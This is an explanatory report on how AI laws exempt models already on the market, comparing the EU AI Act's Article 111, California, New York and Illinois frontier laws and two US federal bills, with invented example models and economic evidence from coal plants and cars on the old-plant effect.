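# Ending exemptions for older AI models: deadlines, retrofit duties, deployment triggers and periodic review

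## What it means to exempt existing AI models

Governments have begun to regulate the most capable AI models, and some of those models are already on the market when each new rule takes effect. Drafters can apply the rule to these existing models, give their developers more time to comply, or exempt the models wholly or in part. Such an exemption is usually called grandfathering. Legislators used it for power plants and for buildings that predate a zoning code long before they used it for AI.

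The choice is practical in late 2026. The European Union's AI Act is in force. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with a federal draft. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious federal proposals in early December, none of them yet law. An exemption in any of these texts can last as long as the model does unless the drafters specify when it ends.

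### Frontier models, from training to service

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general AI models of its time. A law needs something easier to measure, and US drafters have mostly used the amount of training computation. California's 2025 statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning by the developer counts toward the total, so a model can start below the threshold and cross it afterwards. Representative Jay Obernolte used nearly the same wording in July 2026 in the first version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

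Training compute is a stand-in for capability, which is a stand-in for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives three reasons to use it anyway: capability tends to rise with training compute, outsiders can verify the figure, and developers can estimate it before training begins. The paper also warns that a compute threshold becomes outdated as better methods let developers build strong models with less compute.

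During training, the developer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. The developer then releases the finished model by making it available to other people, through a website or paid connection, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model). Californian law calls this step "deploy" and excludes access given to an outsider mainly for building or evaluating the model. The EU calls it "placing on the market", and the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before that point, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

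Serving a model means running it on computers after its release to answer users' requests, and it can go on for years. The developer keeps a good deal of control throughout and can add filters, restrict access or switch the model off without retraining it. With an open-weight model, other people run copies on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

These stages matter because a rule can apply at any of them. A duty to test a model before release does not cover a model that has already been released, even if the law contains no written exemption, but a duty on whoever serves the model applies as long as the model is in use.

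### Two models on either side of a date

Alder and Birch are two invented models from rival companies. Each was built with about 3 × 10^26 operations of computation, and they get the same scores on every test, including tests of how much they would help someone plan a cyberattack. Alder's developer finished training it in March 2027 and released it on 15 June. Birch's developer finished in May and released it on 15 July.

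On 1 July 2027, between the releases of Alder and Birch, a new law began to apply. It requires the developer of a frontier model to have outside evaluators test the model for catastrophic risks, to publish the results, and to protect the model's weights from theft to a set standard. The legislature exempted existing models, meaning those released before the cut-off date of 1 July. Birch's developer therefore has all three duties and Alder's has none, although Birch is no more dangerous than Alder.

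An exemption with a cut-off date must specify what has to happen before that date. If the drafters had exempted models *trained* before 1 July, both Alder and Birch would be exempt, since both developers had finished training by then. For "high-risk" AI systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) uses the day the first unit of a given type and model went on the EU market, so later units of the same unchanged design share the exemption.

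Alder's exemption is total, but grandfathering can also be partial. Stavins, in *Regulating By Vintage*, a column on environmental policy, applies the word both to older units that escape a new standard altogether and to older units that face a weaker one. Alder's exemption would therefore still be grandfathering if the legislature had required its developer to guard the weights but not to arrange the tests. Transition relief is a broader term that covers any easing of a new rule for those who acted before it, including delay and compensation. Searching statutes for either term is not much help. Shavell (2007), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, notes that the word "grandfathering" seldom appears in statutes, though it is common everywhere else.

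### Four ways for Alder's exemption to end

The simplest way to end an exemption is to set a deadline. If the legislature ends the exemption on 1 July 2029, Alder's developer must either meet the rule by then or stop offering the model. The date stays the same whatever happens to Alder in the meantime, but it has no effect on Alder if the developer retires the model in 2028.

A provision like this is a sunset clause in the sense that it ends the exemption on a set date. Lawyers often use the phrase for a law or provision that itself expires, such as the three-year bar on state laws about AI model development in the federal draft that the Future of Privacy Forum examined. Confusing the two meanings can reverse the result. If the invented testing law expired in 2029, neither developer would have to comply with it from then on, but if only the exemption expired, both would have to comply in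 full.

When the exemption ends, Alder's developer has a retrofit duty, which is a duty to change, test, document or protect an existing model so that it meets a standard that did not exist when the developer built it. For Alder, this would mean hiring the evaluators two years after release, publishing what they find and moving the weights to more secure storage. The legislature has to write the retrofit duty separately from the date the exemption ends, because it may want to require less of Alder than of Birch, or something different.

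A modification trigger depends on what the developer does. Suppose that in February 2028 Alder's developer trains the model further and enables it to operate a web browser. If the change is big enough under the law, the exemption ends and Alder counts as new, but if the developer never changes Alder, the exemption never ends. The trigger's effect therefore depends mostly on which changes count. The EU's test for high-risk systems is a significant change in design. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives bill has a test for "substantial modification" that is based on how the developer deploys the model. Its examples include releasing weights and adding a feature, if the change calls for a new risk assessment. Publishing Alder's weights unaltered clearly could count under the House test but arguably would not under the EU test, because the design stays the same.

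A deployment-scale trigger applies the law to a model once enough people use it. Suppose the law covers any frontier model with more than 20 million monthly users, whatever its age. If a model called Alder has 4 million at release and passes 20 million in November 2028, its developer's duties start then. If Alder levels off at 19 million, they never start. There is some precedent for this in existing law. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the number of users is among the criteria the European Commission may use to decide that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

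The last way is periodic reassessment, a review of the existing model at fixed intervals whether or not anything has gone wrong. The regulator reviews Alder in July 2029 and every two years after that. Each time, it can keep the exemption, impose some of the duties or end the exemption. Alder's developer knows when each review will happen but not how it will turn out, whereas under a deadline it knows in advance that the exemption will end and when.

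Two years is a long time to wait if somebody finds in October 2027 that a simple trick gets around Alder's refusals. Legislators can cover that case with a reopener, a clause that lets the regulator revisit an exemption or permission when a stated event occurs. The European Union added one to the AI Act in 2026 for a different purpose. The EU's AI Office may close an investigation when the company offers binding commitments. It may reopen the case if the facts change materially, or if the company breaks its commitments or supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The clause allows the office to reopen a case but doesn't require it to, and the reopener for Alder would work the same way.

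"Periodic review" can mean reassessing a model or reviewing a rule. California's statute requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year, and a state department to reconsider the definition of "frontier model" annually. Under the July House bill, a federal official would review the computing threshold at least every two years and could only raise it. None of these reviews requires anyone to reassess a particular model, such as Alder.

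### Delay, longer delay and permanent exemption

People use "grace period", "transition" and "grandfathering" for arrangements with very different results. Alder and Birch illustrate the differences between three of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Birch's developer must comply from | Alder's developer must comply from |
|---|---|---|
| No relief | Release, 15 July 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| One-year delay for everyone | 1 July 2028 | 1 July 2028 |
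| Two extra years for existing models | Release, 15 July 2027 | 1 July 2029 |
| Permanent exemption for existing models | Release, 15 July 2027 | No date |

A delay for everyone postpones the benefits of the rule but treats the two companies alike. A longer delay for existing models treats the companies differently until it ends. It has the same effect as an exemption with a sunset clause and differs only in drafting. A permanent exemption treats the companies differently for as long as Alder stays in service. "Permanent" here means that the clause has no end date. It may still have a modification trigger, and a later legislature can always repeal it.

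All three appear in the European Union's July 2026 regulation amending the AI Act. Legislators postponed the main high-risk rules for both old and new systems, from August 2026 to December 2027 for one group and from August 2027 to August 2028 for another. They gave companies with content generators already on the market four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking their output as machine-made. They also kept an exemption with no end date, which they called a "grace period", for most high-risk systems already on the market. A system loses this exemption only if its design changes significantly.

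Delaying a law can also widen its exemption for existing systems. The side-by-side text in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 111* shows that, before the amendment, the open-ended exemption covered high-risk systems that reached the market before 2 August 2026. Legislators then tied the cut-off to the date on which the high-risk rules begin to apply, which had just been postponed. Systems launched between the old and new cut-offs, a gap of 16 months for one group and 24 for the other, are now exempt too. Similarly, if the invented law started a year late and its cut-off date moved with it, Birch would count as an existing model and be exempt.

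Developers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* calls this longer delay with a firm end "grandfathering". That is a fair use of the word, but the word alone does not show whether older models ever have to comply.

### Why legislators grant exemptions, and why they end them

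The usual reasons for an exemption are fairness, cost and politics. Hsu (2006) recounts that when the US Congress imposed new pollution controls in 1977 and spared existing plants, the argument was that a sudden change would frustrate the expectations of owners who had invested under the old rules, and that fitting controls during construction was cheaper than adding them later. Shavell illustrates the cost point with a factory whose owner installed a lawful smoke scrubber five years ago. To switch to a better scrubber now on sale, the owner would have to pay for it and for removing the old one, while the public would gain only the difference between the two. Politically, according to Grist's *Moving beyond vintage differentiated regulation*, established firms like rules that burden newcomers, and legislators can protect existing constituents by putting most of the cost on factories not yet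 built.

The example shows the reasons for ending an exemption. Birch's developer pays for testing and security that its rival does not, though both sell the same thing to the same customers. Alder can do as much harm as Birch for as long as people run it, and the exemption may lead them to run it for longer. Huber (2019) observes that owners may keep using ageing assets when the law shields those assets from new regulation, a tendency known as the old-plant effect.

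## Finding the exemptions in current AI laws

The European Union put its exemptions for existing AI into one clause, Article 111, near the end of the AI Act. Drafters in the United States have tended not to include such a clause, but older models still escape some American rules because those rules start at release. Searching a bill only for the word "existing" will miss this kind of exemption, so it is safer to go through the text one duty at a time.

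### What starts a duty, and what ends an exemption

Four events start most duties in AI law: the release of a model, a change to a model, a calendar date, and the developer's growth past a certain size. Duties that start with a release or a change don't apply to an old model that its developer leaves unchanged. A duty that starts on a calendar date applies to every model in use that day unless the drafters wrote an exemption. A duty that starts when a developer becomes large usually covers all the developer's models, including old ones, though it may not require much for a model that has been in service for years.

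The verb often settles the matter. "Deploy" and "introduce" describe something a developer does once, while "operate" describes something it does every day.

If a law exempts existing models from a duty, the reader needs to know whether the exemption ever ends. It may end on a set date, or only when a particular event occurs, in which case it matters whether the developer can avoid that event by leaving the model unchanged. It also matters whether companies can still gain the exemption by releasing a model before the cut-off date.

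### Article 111 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and AI systems. A model is what training produces. A system is a product that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and many systems contain a general-purpose model. Article 111 treats models and systems differently, so the same technology can fall under several of its paragraphs.

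The deadline of 2 August 2027 applies to all general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025, even if their developers haven't changed them since, although Commission guidance excuses developers from retraining in some cases. *Ai Act, cosa è cambiato dal 2 dicembre?* (Tremolada, 2026) lists the deadline among the next dates that companies have to prepare for.

High-risk systems get much more generous treatment. Older ones in private use stay exempt indefinitely unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of older systems "intended to be used by public authorities" must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. So a company selling an applicant-ranking tool to private employers may never have to comply, but it would have to meet the 2030 deadline if it sold a similar tool to ministries.

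Article 111 also covers AI components of the EU's own large databases, such as those for visas and border control. If a component is in place before 2 August 2027, its operators have until 31 December 2030 to make it comply.

These exemptions do not protect older systems from the Act's outright bans, which are in Article 5. The paragraphs on high-risk systems and EU databases both keep Article 5 in force, so a banned system is illegal regardless of its age.

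The EU can exempt a tool from its high-risk rules even when the model inside it gets no exemption. Suppose the developer of Alder, the invented model released on 15 June 2027, sells it in the EU. Alder must meet the EU's current rules for general-purpose models because it came out after August 2025. A chatbot that runs on Alder must mark its output as machine-made from the first day. But if another company launches, also on 15 June, a hiring tool that runs on Alder, the tool is exempt from the high-risk rules for hiring tools because they start in December 2027. It can stay exempt indefinitely, unless its provider significantly changes its design.

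Article 111 of the EU AI Act has a flaw that other drafters could easily copy. It applies "this Regulation" to older high-risk systems only after a significant design change, and "this Regulation" means the whole Act, not just its high-risk chapter. Emotion-recognition software is on the high-risk list, and whoever uses it also has a separate duty to inform the people it analyses. Read literally, Article 111 would exempt users of older emotion-recognition systems from that duty. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, the duty has applied to all systems since 2 August 2026, whatever their release date. Cooley's reading is probably what legislators intended, but they could have avoided the doubt by listing the duties that the exemption covers.

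### One early unit exempts the later ones

Companies sell the same software to new customers every week, so a great deal depends on the EU rule that later units share the first one's exemption. The European Union set it out in recital 39 of its July 2026 regulation. A recital is an introductory paragraph that guides the interpretation of a law without being a rule itself. The first unit must have been lawfully on the market or in service before the cut-off. Providers can then go on selling units of the same "type and model" with no added obligations and no extra certification. ("Model" has its everyday product sense here, as in a model of car.)

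A company could therefore license a hiring tool to one customer on 1 December 2027, the day before the rules start, and sell identical copies to thousands of employers in 2031. All the copies would be exempt.

In *EU's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes For Cos*, Van Eecke and Eastwood (2025) pointed out that this departs from the EU's approach to physical products such as electronics. The rules for a physical product normally depend on when each unit reaches the market, so a manufacturer cannot keep making an old design for years after the rules change. They were writing about the Commission's original proposal, but the rule on first units remained in the final text.

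Recital 39 also contains two conflicting tests. Later units are exempt as long as the design "remains unchanged", but the full rules apply only after a "significant change". Providers often release minor security patches, which change the design but not significantly, so the recital doesn't settle whether a patched system stays exempt. Article 111, the binding text, refers only to significant changes, which gives a provider who ships small patches the stronger argument for keeping the exemption. Someone drafting a similar clause should pick one test and use it throughout.

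### How the delay enlarged the exempt class

When legislators postponed the high-risk rules, they also moved the cut-off for the exemption, and for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, they moved it further than the rules. The old wording of Article 111, which the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website shows beside the new, set the same cut-off for every high-risk system, although the rules for AI inside regulated products were due to start a year later than the rest. Companies that launched such a system in the year between the cut-off and the start of those rules would have had to comply once the rules began, but now they are exempt too.

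| High-risk group | Start of the rules, before and after | Cut-off for the exemption, before and after | Extra time to join the exempt class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027; 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2026; 2 August 2028 | 24 months |

For AI inside regulated products, legislators delayed the rules by one year and widened the exemption by two years. Both exempt groups were still open in December 2026, so companies could qualify by launching a system before the cutoff.

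Critics pointed out this effect months before the final vote. In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) interviewed Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, who called the provision "a loophole". He worried mainly that companies would have the most to gain from launching risky systems early, because those systems carry the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said that a hiring system launched before 2 December 2027, for example, might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, expected that a large share of the high-risk systems on sale by then would never have to comply.

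Nine civil society organisations made the same argument in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (June 2026), a joint paper that urged members of the Parliament to vote against the whole package. They also disputed that delay would give companies legal certainty, and argued that timely guidance and properly funded authorities would have provided more certainty than a new date.

In a January press release, the EU's two data protection bodies expressed concern about the postponement and invited legislators to consider keeping the original timetable for some of the duties (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The law firm Reed Smith notes that both bodies had already objected in 2021 to exempting systems already on the market.

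The case for delay was mostly about readiness. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE argued in February 2026 that technical standards would not be ready, guidance was still pending and several countries had not finished setting up their enforcement authorities. Without these, according to its *AI omnibus* (2026), "compliance is not realistically possible". Legislators gave nearly the same reasons in recital 40, adding that these gaps could significantly increase costs. The European Parliament adopted its position by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

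Those are decent reasons to start the rules late, but not to permanently exempt systems launched in the meantime. Once the standards exist, the provider of a 2026 hiring tool can use them just as the provider of a 2028 tool can. In recital 39, the legislators justified the exemption partly as giving providers "sufficient time". That is an argument for a deadline, and they did set deadlines for general-purpose models and for systems meant for public authorities. One could also argue that changing an old product costs more than building a new one correctly, but the legislators did not make that argument in either recital.

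The rush to market is still only a prediction, and Lagodinsky and Vranken offered no figures for launches that companies had brought forward. Van Eecke and Eastwood, who advise businesses and were not campaigning against the proposal, also expected most companies to speed up their launches, which makes the prediction somewhat more credible.

### What happened on 2 December 2026

The earliest deadline in Article 111 passed on 2 December 2026. Since then, providers of content generators that were on the market before 2 August 2026 have had to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. Providers of newer generators had to do so from release.

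The four-month extension was a late compromise. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had proposed six months and the Council of member states agreed, while the Parliament wanted three. Legislators justified the extra time in recital 38 as letting providers adapt without disrupting the market.

They gave no extension for the Act's other transparency duties, such as telling the public when content is a deepfake. According to Cooley's summary, those duties began on 2 August 2026 for every system, though nobody has to label content published before then.

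A new ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, also took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers general-purpose image generators as well as specialised apps. A system is banned if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Existing systems are not exempt, so providers of older generators may have had to add filters by that date, which is in effect a retrofit duty, although the law does not use the term.

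The maximum fine for failing to mark content is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). For breaking the ban, it is €35 million or 7%, again whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the limit in both cases.

Some providers had prepared well ahead. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its model Claude. Public bodies were less ready. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reported on the day of the deadline that officials were still drafting common EU standards for marking and that companies did not know which standard to follow in some situations. Poland had opened an enforcement office on 28 October, which the article describes as the first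 of its kind in the EU. It is too early to tell whether the deadline worked. Tremolada's account, four days after the deadline, lists duties and maximum fines but no penalties imposed and no count of providers who had complied.

Unfinished standards were a main reason legislators postponed the high-risk rules by 12 or 16 months. They kept the marking deadline even though the standards for marking were also unfinished, though providers had a voluntary code of practice to follow.

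### The state laws of California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed SB 315. All three require a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an older one. The report describes the model and, for large developers, summarizes their assessments of its catastrophic risks.

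A developer never has to publish this report for a model that it released before its state's law took effect and has not substantially modified since. This exemption is not written in any clause, so it has no end date.

The duty to have a safety framework, a published document on how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks, works differently. In California, this duty falls on large developers and covers their frontier models regardless of release date, so they cannot leave out an old model merely because it predates the law. New York's and Illinois's laws follow the same general plan, and the same reading probably holds there. Whether a framework includes old models depends on how its scope is worded. A framework that covers the developer's frontier models includes them, but one that covers only models the developer is about to deploy does not.

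How much this achieves for an old model is less clear. The parts of a framework that describe continuing work, such as protecting unreleased weights from theft, matter for as long as the weights exist. Other parts concern the decision to release a model, which has already been made for an existing one. The framework is also general, and findings about a particular model appear in that model's transparency report. The public may therefore learn how a company tests its models but never see the results for one that millions of people use.

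California's duty to report serious safety incidents applies to models of any age because the incident itself triggers it.

### Two federal bills

Representative Obernolte's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act differ greatly in how far they cover existing models. No serious federal proposal had become law by early December 2026, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's count. This comparison uses the July 2026 texts of both bills, which Congress may still change.

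In the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the main duties follow the state pattern. A developer must publish a transparency report on a frontier model that is "new or includes a substantial modification". A large developer must have a safety framework that applies to "each frontier model of such developer". The framework is due one year after enactment or 90 days after the developer first counts as large, whichever is later.

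Suppose Congress had enacted this bill on 1 July 2027 in place of the invented testing law. Birch, released on 15 July, would need a transparency report at release, but Alder, released in June, would not need one. If both developers were already large, then by 1 July 2028 each would need a framework that covered its model. Both would also have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. The bill's audits would also cover the developer's practice as a whole.

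The bill's list of definitions does not include "new", which is a weakness. Most people would say that Alder is not new on 2 July 2027, but it is harder to say whether it becomes new when its developer first offers it to customers in another country or under another name.

Another provision is unusual because it uses the verb "operate". Starting a year after enactment, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, and faces a $10,000 fine for each day it does so. This clearly covers Alder, which its developer operates daily. The statement contains only addresses, owners and contact details, so it does little for safety. But a legislature that wanted to apply a testing or security duty to existing models could use the same verb and would need hardly any other transitional language.

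The House bill could also exempt older models later, because its computing threshold can only go up. If it rose to 5 × 10^26 operations, Alder and Birch, at 3 × 10^26, would no longer count as frontier models for any obligation that arose afterwards, however many people still used them. The official in charge has to set the threshold so that it still covers models that pose catastrophic risk, which provides some protection. But raising a threshold to keep up with newer and larger models can exempt older ones without an explicit exemption.

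Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), defines a frontier model by what it can do, with no computing threshold. Its central duty requires a provider to give the National Security Agency access to the model, including its weights, at least 21 days before introducing it into commerce. The provider must also enter the model in a public registry before introducing it. Those provisions do not apply either duty when a provider modifies a model, and they set no date for covering models already on sale.

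Under this bill, Alder's developer would never owe the agency anything. The penalty clause sets a fine of at least $100,000 for each day that a model is available, but only someone who violated the access duty has to pay it. Alder's developer could not have violated that duty, because the duty did not exist when it released the model.

The registry is supposed to list frontier models "that are available to the public", which would include Alder, but the only duty to register applies before a model is introduced. The registry would therefore omit models that people were already using, unless their providers volunteered to register them.

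If the bill became law on 1 July 2027 and Birch was released on 15 July, the deadline for giving the agency access to the model would have been 24 June, a week before enactment. Birch's developer also could not register before release, because the government would have until 29 September to set up the registry. A court would be unlikely to punish a company for missing a deadline that had passed before the law existed, but a sentence or two of transitional text would remove the doubt.

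The drafters could cover existing models with a small addition requiring providers of frontier models already in commerce to register and give access within, say, 90 days of the registry's opening. Without a similar requirement, the government would learn a good deal about future models through the bill but nothing about those in use when it passes.

### The duties side by side

In the table, "no exemption" means that the duty reaches existing models as soon as it applies to anyone.

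| Law or bill | Duty | What starts it | When existing models lose their exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Obey the bans, including the new one on sexual deepfakes | Calendar date; 2 December 2026 for the new ban | No exemption |
| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models | Release, since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk rules, private use | Release, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No date; only on a significant design change |
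| EU AI Act | High-risk rules, systems meant for public authorities | Same as for private use | 2 August 2030, or earlier on a significant design change |
| EU AI Act | Rules for AI components of large EU databases | Start date of each rule | 31 December 2030 |
| EU AI Act | Mark synthetic content | Release, since 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Other transparency duties | Calendar date, 2 August 2026 | No exemption, on Cooley's reading |
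| California, New York, Illinois | Transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified model | No date; only on substantial modification |
| California, New York, Illinois | Safety framework | Being a large developer once the law applies | No exemption in California; probably none in the other two |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified model | No date; only on substantial modification |
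| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Safety framework; disclosure statement | One year after enactment, or 90 days after becoming large if later | No exemption |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Incident report | The developer learns of an incident | No exemption |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (bill) | Give the National Security Agency access | 21 days before introduction into commerce | No date and no modification trigger |
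| Secure A.I. Development Act (bill) | Register the model | Before introduction into commerce | No date and no modification trigger |

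## Judging what an exemption without an end date will do

An exemption without an end date does little harm if old models soon leave the market anyway. When US legislators exempted existing coal plants from new pollution controls in the 1970s, they expected the plants to close soon. Four decades later, more than 40% of the boilers were still running, partly because of the exemption. Whether old AI models would also stay in use depends on what it costs a developer to keep them running and to replace them.

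### The owner's choice

An owner has already paid for an old unit, so its purchase price no longer affects the decision to replace it. The owner compares the cost of running the old unit for another year with the full cost of a new one, which includes building it, running it and meeting the rules for new units. The old unit stays in service as long as it is cheaper. An exemption favors the old unit because it leaves the cost of compliance only on the new one.

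Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, works this out for a competitive industry whose machines need more maintenance as they age. A firm buys a new machine if the profit over the machine's life at least covers its price:

∫₀ᵀ [NR − C(t)] e^(−rt) dt ≥ M

NR is the yearly net revenue from a machine before maintenance, C(t) is the cost of maintaining it at age t, r is the interest rate, M is the price of the machine and T is the age at which the firm scraps it. Competition pushes NR down until the two sides are equal. The firm then scraps each machine when its yearly maintenance cost reaches its net revenue, C(T) = NR.

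Suppose a new rule raises M, but only for new machines. Firms stop buying them until prices, and therefore NR, have risen enough to cover the extra cost. Owners of old machines receive the higher prices too, without paying the extra cost, so the exemption becomes a valuable asset that they lose if they scrap the machine. They can afford rising maintenance bills for longer, so T goes up and the stock of machines gets older.

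A stricter rule for new machines makes an exempt old machine more valuable. If new machines are much cleaner than old ones, tightening the rule can increase total pollution for a while, because fewer owners replace their machines. Stavins says that whether this happens depends on the industry, and the evidence supports him.

### An example in cost per million tokens

Developers usually charge for a model by the million tokens, a token being a word or part of one. Suppose Alder, the invented exempt model, costs its developer $4.00 per million tokens to serve. The developer could replace it with Cedar, a new model of the same quality that costs $2.50 to serve because it needs less computation. Training Cedar would add $1.00 per million tokens over its life, for a total of $3.50. Alder's training cost doesn't count because the developer has already paid it.

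Suppose the duties in the invented testing law cost $40 million per model. If a model serves 50 trillion tokens over its life, that adds $0.80 to the cost of every million tokens.

| Situation | Keep Alder | Replace it with Cedar | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | $4.00 | $3.50 | Cedar |
| Law that exempts Alder | $4.00 | $4.30 | Alder |
| Law that covers both | $4.80 | $4.30 | Cedar |

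With the exemption, the developer keeps the untested model, which is more expensive to serve. Any duty on Alder that cost more than $0.30 per million tokens would reverse that choice, so the legislature would not have to impose the full $0.80.

The delay lasts until new models become cheap enough to offset the cost of compliance. If the cost of serving a new model falls by 20% a year, a replacement costs $3.80 including compliance after one year, and the developer switches. If it falls by only 4% a year, the switch takes four years. Stricter rules for new models also lengthen the delay. If compliance costs $1.50 and the cost of serving a new model falls by 20% a year, the developer keeps Alder for three years instead of one.

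Volume also matters, because testing a model costs about the same however many people use it. If the $40 million is spread over 500 trillion tokens, it comes to 8 cents per million tokens, so Cedar costs $3.58 and the developer replaces Alder at once. On these numbers, the old-plant effect is weakest for the most popular models and strongest for models with a small, steady group of customers. A popular model would still escape the duties while it remained in service, but the exemption would not be the reason the developer kept it.

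### A short-lived effect in cars

In 1981, the United States tightened its limits on carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides for new cars but exempted cars already on the road. As Stavins recounts, the economist Howard Gruenspecht calculated in 1982 how this affected emissions from all cars. He combined his estimate of how strongly car sales and scrapping respond to prices with a separate estimate of how much the standards added to the cost of a new car.

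He found that the standards would reduce sales of new cars by 2% to 5% over the first five years. People would keep their old cars longer, so total carbon monoxide emissions would be about 1% higher over the first four years than without the standards. Hydrocarbon emissions would be up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions would fall from the start. By 1990, enough old cars would be off the road that carbon monoxide emissions would be 4.5% lower, and hydrocarbon emissions 15% lower, than without the standards.

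So the rule did backfire, according to Gruenspecht's figures, but only slightly and for a few years. He also calculated that paying $250 to scrap a 15-year-old car would have given cleaner air than either the new standards or no change. The case gives some support for exempting old products, provided that they wear out as fast as cars do.

### The coal plants that did not retire

Power plants last much longer. Congress set the first federal limits for new ones in 1970, and in 1977 it added New Source Review, a permit process for plants built after 7 August of that year. In practice, a large new coal boiler needed a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust gas. An existing boiler didn't need one unless a "major modification" significantly raised its emissions.

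In 2012, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the price of a scrubber for a typical 700-megawatt coal unit at $269 million to $329 million (*Air Emissions and Electricity Generation at U.S. Power Plants*). Congress had expected every plant to eventually install such equipment or shut down.

In 1977 it was reasonable to expect that exempt coal plants would close as they aged. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022 draft; published in 2025) reports that people then thought a plant's ordinary economic life was about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee predicted that most of the 200 coal plants then over twenty years old would close within 5 to 20 years. With a 30-year life, even the newest exempt boilers would have closed by about 2007, but over 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still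 operating in 2018.

Some owners spent heavily to keep their exempt plants. By the late 1980s, several exempt plants belonging to the utility Duke Energy were often or always out of service. Citing court documents, Bialek and colleagues report that Duke replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers between 1988 and 2000 instead of scrapping the plants, at several times the original cost of the whole generating unit.

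In 2010, the United States still had 1,485 fossil-fuel generating units that had started up in or before 1978, 43% of the units GAO examined. These older units produced less than half the electricity from fossil fuels but most of the pollution.

| In 2010 | Older units' share of the fossil-fuel total | Older units' emissions per megawatt-hour, compared with newer units |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 45% | – |
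| Sulphur dioxide | 75% | 3.6 times as much |
| Nitrogen oxides | 64% | 2.1 times as much |
| Carbon dioxide | 54% | 1.3 times as much |

These figures overstate the effect of the exemption, though people often cite them as a measure of it. Coal supplied 93% of the older units' electricity but only 47% of the newer units', and coal is far dirtier than gas whatever the age of the boiler. Part of that difference comes from another law, which restricted new gas and oil plants from 1978 to 1987.

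Comparing only coal units is fairer. In 2010, 63% of the newer units had sulphur controls, against 26% of the older ones. The older coal units without these controls generated about 18% of the electricity from fossil fuels but emitted 55% of the sulphur dioxide. Nine years later, Legal Planet's *EPA’s Return to Bush-Era Clean Air Act Reforms Sacrifices Agency’s* (2019) reported, from Environmental Protection Agency data, that more than 80% of coal plants still had emission rates above those that New Source Review typically requires.

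Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke, who wrote a book on this history, call the exemption the Clean Air Act's "tragic flaw" (*The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act*, The Regulatory Review, 2016). But old plants could have lasted for other reasons, such as cheap coal, rising demand or good engineering. Blaming the exemption requires showing that the same plants would have closed sooner without it.

### How much longer the exemption kept plants open

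Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, examined 44 privately owned utilities from 1969 to 1983. Air rules were stricter in some places than in others, so the researchers could check whether utilities under stricter rules had older equipment. They concluded that regulation had increased the equipment's average age by 3.29 years, or about a quarter.

The most recent estimate is larger. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) compares exempt coal boilers with boilers subject to New Source Review. It uses a new dataset of each state's sulphur rules to separate the effect of the exemption from that of other regulation. An exempt boiler was 2.4 percentage points less likely to retire in a given year, a reduction of 60%, which implies a yearly chance of about 1.6% instead of 4%. If those rates held for ten years,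 15% of the exempt boilers would close, compared with 34% without the exemption.

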